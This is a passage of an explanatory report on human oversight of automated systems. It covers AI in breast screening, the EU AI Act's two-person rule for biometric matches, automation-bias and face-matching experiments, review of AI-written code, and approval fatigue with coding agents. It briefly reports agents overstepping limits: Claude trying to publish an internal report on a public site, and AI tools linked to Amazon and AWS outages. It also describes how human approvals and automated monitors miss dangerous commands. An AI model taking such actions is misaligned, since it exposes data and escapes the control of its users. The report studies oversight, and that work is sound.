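These figures don't show which design works best. The studies used different software, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study because the three studies addressed different questions. Only MASAI both assigned women at random and reported what happened to them between screening rounds. It is therefore the best evidence that a programme can drop most second readings, provided it also adopts the rest of the Swedish system.

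### The British trial and national standards

A British trial called EDITH is comparing double reading with two designs that use software. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three randomly assigned groups. In one, two experts read each scan without software. In another, the software looks for cancers after an expert has read the scan. In the third, the software rates the scan first, and if the rating is low, one expert reads the scan instead of two.

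The trial has started late. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported an April start when the government announced the trial in February 2025, but the first invitations went out in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. Cambridge is the first of about 30 sites, and the researchers plan to include 660,000 women.

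EDITH's main outcomes are the rates of cancer detection and recall. In MASAI, detection rose a lot while interval cancers hardly changed, so EDITH's first results won't settle whether one reader misses more of the dangerous tumours. The researchers will follow the women for another four years to find out. If the three groups are equal in size, each will be about four times as large as each group in MASAI, which should make the confidence interval for interval cancers about half as wide.

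NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* suggests that a successful trial could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. At the reading speeds given earlier, dropping the second reading for 90% of the 2.1 million scans a year would save between 17,000 and 25,000 hours, roughly the work of 11 to 16 full-time staff. This estimate leaves out preparation and meetings about disputed scans, but it suggests that each of these specialists would save only a little time. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, said the trial would not be a quick fix for the shortage of radiologists. More than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

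Two readers are still the standard in Britain. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as of July 2026, also favour two readers. They suggest giving the two readers software and advise against replacing them with a single reader who has software, but rate the evidence for both pieces of advice as very uncertain. They make no separate recommendation on the MASAI design, in which the most suspicious scans still get two readers.

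Italy has gone further. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new national guidelines suggest using software to choose which scans need two radiologists, which it describes as a first in Europe. The guidelines advise against using software as the second reader. They are not binding, so regions can keep having two radiologists read every scan. The head of the Italian screening group that helped write them expects the time saved on second readings to help regions offer screening to women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. Many regions can't yet invite these women because they have too few radiologists.

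## Two people checking a machine's decision

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for software that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have checked it. Whether this protects anyone depends on how often the second person catches a software mistake that the first person accepted. The breast-screening trials did not measure that, and the few experiments that tested it found little or no benefit.

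### The European rule for biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the Act covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. This includes cameras used to spot banned fans at a football ground, but not passport gates, because they only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be.

The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars an organisation from acting or making a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement is fixed, so it applies whatever the software's confidence level and however sure the first reviewer is. Either person can block action on a match by refusing to confirm it. A wrong approval leads staff to stop or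 accuse the wrong person, and a wrong refusal dismisses a genuine match.

The rule has one exemption, for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. It applies only where EU or national lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, so a police force that is short of staff can't exempt itself. But in these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Other articles of the Act forbid police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output, so even an exempt force needs at least one person to look at the evidence.

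### What "separately" requires

The Act does not define "separately". Recital 73 comes closest to explaining it, but it is part of the preamble, which guides courts without being binding. According to the copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, the two people may belong to the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

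The rule most naturally means that each person must examine the match and reach a decision, so a supervisor can't simply countersign. But neither the article nor the recital forbids telling the second reviewer that the first has already confirmed the match, so a check made with that knowledge would probably satisfy the rule. Unless the log recorded the time spent, it would also look much the same whether the second reviewer had compared the faces for five minutes or clicked after two seconds.

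Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would take very little effort. Both look at the same images on a screen, and the software can withhold one person's verdict until the other has given theirs. The machine's answer is harder to hide, since reviewers see a match only because the software has proposed it. A supplier could show them several similar faces without marking the one the software selected, and sometimes include a set with no match. The Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act and could use them to specify how separate the two checks must be.

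### When the duty begins

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendments did not change Article 14, so the two-person rule and its exemption remain as lawmakers wrote them in 2024.

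Systems already in use get longer, as the table shows. Large EU databases for borders and policing have a timetable of their own.

| Type of system | When the two-person rule applies |
|---|---|
| First sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| First sold or used before then | Only after a significant change to its design |
| First sold or used before then, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

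The grace period applies to each model of system, not each installation. If a supplier sells one face-matching system before December 2027, identical ones sold later are also exempt, so a football club that buys one in 2029 will not need a second reviewer under this rule. A major redesign would end the exemption.

### Oversight duties that set no number

The rest of Article 14 applies to all high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The article does not specify how many overseers are needed, so one person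 may be enough for a system that rejects thousands of job applicants.

Most of these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a legal study in French, warns that such duties may be weak because the organisation that has to comply also judges what is proportionate. In Kaplow's terms, these duties are standards, while the biometric provision is a rule. An inspector can check a log for two names much more easily than establish that one person's oversight was "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet set a clear standard for effective oversight.

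The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not specify how many people must check a machine's decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene.

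A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human reviewer simply approves everything. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That would presumably still be true if a second bank employee followed the score as closely as the first.

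### How people come to rely on a machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information in front of them contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was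 not.

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 84 without it. An institution that removed the machine would therefore avoid the errors the machine introduces but have more errors overall.

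### Crews of two

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person helps. They found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss events the machine had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone did the flying task, again with six chances to make each kind of mistake.

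On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. If two people erred independently, and a pair obeyed a wrong instruction only when both members would have obeyed it alone, pairs would obey about 29% of them (54% × 54%), or 1.8 of the six. A similar calculation gives 0.6 missed events. The experiment had enough participants that it would almost certainly have detected improvements that large, though a small benefit could have gone undetected.

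The result is still weaker evidence against a two-person rule than it looks, because the second student could speak up but not veto anything. One student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Article 14(5) lets either reviewer stop a match and doesn't require them to do another task at the same time.

The participants in both of these experiments were students earning course credit, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the people in Skitka's research as flight crews. A related study with pairs of airline pilots in a simulator also found automation bias, but according to Skitka it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

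The same experiment tested three other remedies. Some students had to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Others learned about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. They obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. These results raise doubts about a law that mainly orders people to verify.

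Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires the two reviewers to be trained. But the 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general duty to make staff competent in using AI, and organisations now only have to take measures to support their learning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points out another gap. Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although the bias arises among the staff of the organisation that uses the system.

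### The Berlin experiments

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly instead of counting errors. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of the participants' three tasks was to supervise software that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two sets of raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed they shared this task with a partner at the next workstation, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

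| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| A pair combined, counting checks by either person | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone, and the gap widened as the session went on. Pairs together made 13 more checks than individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Cymek and colleagues concluded that adding a person had not made the system more reliable. Cymek later found the same social loafing when second reviewers could see a partner's ratings.

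That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment. If working with a partner had not changed anyone's effort, two people each checking a random 78% of the diagnoses would together have covered about 95%, or 137 of them. On these averages, loafing removed roughly half of the possible gain. The published statistics are compatible with pairs making anywhere from six fewer checks to 31 more than people working alone. Even this range may be too narrow, because the test appears to count each pair twice.

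The instructions also encouraged loafing, because one partner's check counted for both and a second check of the same diagnosis was worth nothing. Requiring both people to confirm every match removes that reason to skip a check, though it can't make the second person look carefully. The software in the experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort, not errors caught.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where the software did fail, pairs did better than people working alone only if the pair's members expected individual feedback. The logs under Article 14(5) could supply part of this feedback, since they record who confirmed which match. To supply the rest, a football ground could plant photographs of staff who resemble people on the list and tell each reviewer afterwards how many they had wrongly confirmed.

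### Experiments with current AI systems

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare one person with two people checking the same output of a current AI system. Recent experiments mostly study people working alone, and find that they benefit from good advice but are still misled by bad advice.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers examined requests for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person being sued does not respond. With an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages in the documents, reviewers made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements, and they checked most requirements significantly faster. They showed no sign of missing more defects, but the files contained so few defects that such an effect could easily have gone undetected.

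*AI Knows Best?* (2025) focused on cases where the AI was wrong. Experienced tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions after seeing the AI's label. In those cases, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 76% of the time, both significantly more often than without a suggestion from the AI. Expertise helped, but if two tutors were each misled two times in three, both would be misled at least 44% of the time unless their errors tended to fall on different cases.

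Medical trials have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But they did not reliably do better than the AI alone. In another trial, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

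In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered quiz questions with two AI advisers. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases. The teams treated agreement between the machines as evidence, which is reasonable only if the machines do not share faults. The experiment did not compare teams with individuals, so it can't show whether teams are better at resisting bad advice.

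*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined the separate answers of people diagnosing cancer into simulated majority-vote committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. If errors had been independent, a committee of three would have reached 75.6%. The committees achieved only about a third of that gain, although their members had never influenced each other. People who had practised with AI but then worked without it were more accurate individually, at 71.0%, but combining their answers into committees added slightly less. Hard cases probably explain much of the shortfall, as they did for the nurses, and hiding the first person's answer from the second can't stop both from getting the same hard case wrong.

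### Calling a second person only when the first disagrees

An organisation could have one person decide without seeing the machine's answer, and bring in a second person only if the first person's answer differs from the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this arrangement with the usual one, in which a single person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to take it.

Suppose a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and that all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right with probability hm. If only one of them is right, the second person picks the right answer with probability h. The arrangement is therefore right with probability

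hm + h²(1−m) + h(1−h)m

Suppose one person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the final decision is right 92.8% of the time, and the second person looks at only 26% of the cases. By comparison, suppose a single person answers first and then sees the AI's advice. If they accept good advice 70% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and bad advice 30% of the time when it was right, they end up right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the AI alone. To reach 92.8% while still accepting 30% of the bad advice, they would have to accept 84% of the good advice.

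The usual arrangement can do better if people can tell good advice from bad well enough. *Beyond AI advice* finds that even a modest ability to do this is enough when people and AI are both only moderately accurate, because the second person then often settles the disagreement wrongly.

This design saves most of the second person's time, but it would not satisfy Article 14(5). If the first person and the software agree on a false match, nobody else looks at it. In the example that happens in only 2% of cases, but this figure assumes that the person and the software make errors independently. People and software are both more likely to go wrong when two faces look alike.

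### Checking faces

People are bad at matching the faces of strangers. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database and listed the faces most like the applicant's, and a person decided whether any of them was the applicant. Students were wrong more than half the time with adults' faces and more than 60% of the time with children's.

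Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than the students, perhaps because officers seldom learn whether a decision was right. A group of specialist examiners with long training scored about 20 percentage points higher. The "competence" that Article 14(5) requires could therefore matter more than the number of people checking. An organisation that assigned two existing staff to the task might satisfy an inspector and still do worse than one with a single expert.

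Two people can also make the same mistake. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video with his driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had watched the video, but had not seen the theft itself, had then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case. The contractor's choice added little evidence, because software that searches millions of photographs for a resemblance tends to find someone who also looks like the suspect to a human. Police could have learned more by asking where Williams was at the time.

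*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared pairs of people with pairs made up of a person and a machine. The 184 participants, including 57 forensic face examiners, rated how likely it was that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the typical examiner scored 0.93 and the typical student 0.68. Of four algorithms given the same test, one from 2015 scored 0.68 and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96.

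The researchers then averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately. Two examiners together did better than one, but an examiner combined with the best algorithm did better still. In the situation covered by Article 14(5), replacing the second reviewer with the same software would add nothing, because that software has already proposed the match. A second algorithm from a different developer might help, provided that it did not mistake the same people for each other.

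The software's advantage over people has grown since then. In NIST's 2018 tests on a large database of good-quality police photographs, the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014, and algorithms have continued to improve. A person who overrules such software after comparing two clear photographs will often be wrong. People can add more when the image is poor or when they know something it doesn't show, such as that the suspect was in prison that day. The second reviewer should therefore look for that kind of evidence instead of comparing the same two faces again.

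### Why the arithmetic favours a second check on face matches

Despite the discouraging experiments, a second check may be more worthwhile for face matches than for payments. In an invented example, 25 banned fans are among 100,000 spectators at a football ground. The software flags all 25, but also 100 other people, only one in 1,000 spectators. A reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 20% of the true ones.

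| | Innocent fans turned away | Banned fans turned away | Matches checked by the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 25 | – |
| One reviewer | 30 | 20 | 125 |
| Two independent reviewers | 9 | 16 | 50 |

The second reviewer has only 50 matches to check, and most of them are false. Of the 25 matches this reviewer rejects, 21 are false. In the payments example, by contrast, most of the second reviewer's objections were mistaken. The software searches so many innocent people that errors are common among its face matches, which gives the second reviewer less reason to approve by routine.

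If the checks cost little, the second review is worthwhile unless admitting a banned fan is more than about five times as harmful as turning away an innocent one. If the two reviewers' judgments are highly dependent, the second review would save only 10 or 11 innocent fans instead of 21. But the second reviewer would presumably also reject about half as many true matches, so the five-to-one threshold would stay about the same.

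The balance may differ for police. People can die if a dangerous suspect walks past a camera and isn't stopped, and a suspect on foot may be gone before a second officer has checked the alert. This is the best argument for the exemption, but it applies only to live alerts. A detective who compares a photograph with a database weeks after a crime has plenty of time to ask a colleague, so a national law that exempted all police use would go further than the argument supports.

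### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. They assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence he reviewed suggests that they can't. He also argues that the policies legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and the supplier can blame that human when something goes wrong.

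In the football example, the two-person rule reduces the number of innocent fans turned away from 30 with a single reviewer to nine. But if the club would not have installed the cameras without the reassurance of two human checks, the rule has raised the number from zero to nine, leaving aside any mistakes the stewards made before. Two signatures may also make a false match harder to contest, since a court could take them for two independent opinions.

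Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. For a face-matching system, this would mean testing pairs of reviewers on known false matches before anyone relied on their judgment.

One answer to Green is that imperfect oversight can still be useful. Skitka's participants, students with other tasks to do, resisted almost half of the machine's wrong instructions. If an organisation will use the system anyway, catching half its mistakes is much better than catching none. Green's objection is therefore strongest against systems an agency would abandon if it could not promise human oversight, and weaker against those already in use.

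A human may also be there for reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, such as slowing a process down, treating the people concerned with dignity and giving someone responsibility for the result. They want lawmakers to state which purpose a human is meant to serve. A second reviewer adds useful delay but may weaken responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a test by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which requires that a system's actions can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. With two reviewers, each can claim to have relied on the other.

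Laux accepts Green's premise that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes treating AI overseers the way democracies treat public officials. Democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions. Laux's six principles include making overseers justify their decisions, appointing them for limited periods, having them decide collectively and making their work transparent and open to challenge in court.

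A two-person rule applies one of these principles, collective decision-making. In Laux's view, it should not be the only safeguard. Reviewers who must write down a reason for confirming a match will find it harder to approve one without checking it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that an overseer needs access to the relevant information and suitable intentions as well as the power to intervene. A security guard whose employer counts how many banned fans he catches can reject a match but has a motive to confirm it.

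Green could reply that documented distrust is as easy to fake as documented oversight, since reviewers can copy the same written reason into every record just as they can click "confirm". The two proposals are still fairly compatible, because Laux describes how to organise the reviewers and Green asks for evidence that the arrangement works. Article 14(5) requires two trained people but does not require anyone to measure how many false matches they let through.

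## Reviewing AI-written code and agents' actions at volume

The stewards at the football ground had at most 125 matches to check, which two people can manage. Software companies have a harder problem because AI tools let engineers produce far more code, while the number of people who can review it grows slowly. Requiring a second approval for every change then either delays the work or becomes a formality.

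### When the work doubles and the staff do not

Suppose a company requires two reviewers for every change to its code. Sixty changes a day, at 15 minutes per reviewer, take 30 hours of review time a day. If AI doubles the output to 120 changes and the company hires nobody, each review has to shrink to 7.5 minutes to keep up. If reviewers still spend 15 minutes, the queue grows by 60 changes a day. After 20 working days, 1,200 changes are waiting, and a new one won't reach a reviewer for another 20 working days.

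The company could instead relax the rule by giving each change only one reviewer or by reserving two for the riskiest half. The table compares three ways to use the same 30 hours. The comparison assumes a reviewer misses 20% of serious faults when given 15 minutes per change and 35% when given 7.5 minutes, and that the riskiest half of the changes contains 90% of the faults. All of these figures are invented.

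| Use of 30 hours on 120 changes | Faults missed if reviewers err independently | Faults missed under high dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers for every change, 7.5 minutes each | 12% | 24% |
| One reviewer for every change, 15 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| Two reviewers for the riskiest half, 15 minutes each | 14% | 21% |

Two hurried reviews catch more faults than one careful review if the reviewers are independent, but if they tend to miss the same faults, the company loses nothing by dropping the second reviewer and giving the first enough time. A company that keeps its two-person rule but lets reviews get shorter may therefore end up with worse protection than one that openly abandons the rule.

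### A company whose developers doubled their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 merged pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase due to AI itself was probably smaller. The main estimate is about 1.5 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

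The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
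| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Even before the surge, 11% of pull requests had no human review, so the company evidently did not enforce a second approval for every change. After the volume tripled and the unreviewed share rose to 32%, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without review. Under a strict rule, reviewers would presumably have approved many of these quickly, as they already did with much of the extra work. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment.

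An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since a correct change may need none. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviews therefore seem to be thinner because of the total amount of work, rather than because reviewers are complacent about AI.

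### What a flat revert rate can show

When a merged change causes trouble, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If weaker review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, developers would have had to undo them.

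A flat revert rate is weak evidence that the reviews were still good, because the number of faults that get through depends on how many the code contains as well as how many the reviewers miss. Suppose 10% of changes have a serious fault and reviewers miss 40% of them, so 4% of changes go through with a fault. If better tools and tests halve the share of faulty changes to 5% while reviewers begin to miss 80%, the figure is still 4%. The revert rate would also stay flat if human review had never caught many faults of this kind, in which case the company lost little by cutting it.

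Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole, and faults that developers repair with a new change. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause no reverts for years. Even if the revert rate stays flat, failures increase as the number of changes grows. By April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

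To measure review quality directly, the company could ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of approved changes and count the faults. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. This would replace a requirement that erodes under pressure with a deliberately chosen one based on risk.

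### Did Amazon order senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code?

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had begun to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's reply that these engineers do not need such approval.

The reports followed a run of failures on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that stopped customers from checking out. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for a 10 March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. In its published account, Amazon says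 only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

A different rule is better documented. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, and record it in an approval tool. As reported, the rule depended on which system the engineer was changing, not on the engineer's rank or use of AI, so it doesn't contradict Amazon's denial, which concerned requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The reset would have ended around June unless Amazon extended it.

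The same documents suggest that a missing approval mattered more than a careless one. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March, to which its AI assistant Q contributed. It lost 6.3 million in the outage on 5 March, in which an engineer had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Adding a second or third approver doesn't help if engineers can bypass approval altogether, so the approval tool may have been the more useful part of the reset.

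Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had introduced a review rule of its own after a December 2025 interruption to a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times blamed an AI coding agent called Kiro. AWS blamed misconfigured access controls, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The new rule was "mandatory peer review for production access", or access to the systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents' access.

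### The cost of relying on senior engineers

Senior approval has an advantage over a check by whoever is free, because an experienced engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date or that a harmless-looking change will affect another system. But there are few such engineers. Suppose a team has eight junior and mid-level engineers and two senior ones. At the output He and colleagues measured in early 2025, the eight would submit about 170 changes a month. At 15 minutes per review, each senior engineer would spend about 21 hours a month reviewing them. At the April 2026 rate, each would spend about 44 hours, more than a quarter of a working month.

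"AI-assisted" is also a poor trigger for a second approval. At the company in that study, about 90% of pull requests carried the label by the end, so a rule based on it would have covered nearly everything. It would also have required a second approval for a trivial AI-assisted change to a help page, but not for a dangerous change written by hand. Where engineers have to declare their use of AI, those in a hurry have a reason not to. A trigger based on the affected system avoids these problems, because software can detect which system a change touches.

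An employer can also reduce the load on reviewers by not rewarding volume. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon revised its role guidelines for software engineers in November 2026 to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

### Approving every action an agent takes

Reviewing an AI agent's actions takes even more decisions than reviewing AI-written code, because an agent may run hundreds of commands to produce a single change. Many coding agents ask the user to approve each command. The user then acts as a second reviewer for an agent that can keep proposing commands without tiring.

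According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

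Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode, which uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

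The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic sells the product and wants it to interrupt users less, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own company's database. But real users show signs of fatigue too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad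 enough to let the agent run almost anything. A requirement that people find tiresome and can switch off may protect fewer actions than a narrower one.

### Approving only what is hard to undo

Auto mode uses this kind of narrower test. It tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive, or reach outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action.

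Reserving human review for the riskiest actions follows from the cost condition, because a wrong approval does little harm if someone can undo it in a minute. It also gives people time to review properly. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and the user spends 30 seconds on each request, or 100 minutes in total. If software passes on only the ten riskiest, the user can spend five minutes on each and finish in half the time.

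The saving is worthwhile only if people use the extra time well. If the software flags 89% of dangerous actions and the user catches 60% of those, together they stop 53% of all dangerous actions. But a user who catches only 15% of the flagged actions does no better than the testers who saw everything. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval before starting a task, which is mildly encouraging. They evidently read plans more critically than single commands, though many may simply have wanted a different approach.

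Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

An approval rule for irreversible actions relies on software to recognise those actions, and it can miss a long series of small, reversible steps that together produce something very hard to undo. Approving the plan as well as the riskiest actions partly addresses this. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

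### A second AI model as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer would solve the capacity problem, since a company can run as many copies as it needs. Cheap checks are worth having even when they are not very independent. In the payments example, a human reviewer at €5 per check paid for itself under high dependence only if a wrong payment cost more than €6,750. If the check cost almost nothing, that threshold would fall to about €610, nearly all of it to cover the cost of wrong refusals. But a second model that repeated every mistake of the first would catch none of them, so it would not be worth using even if it were free.

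*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models and mostly more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

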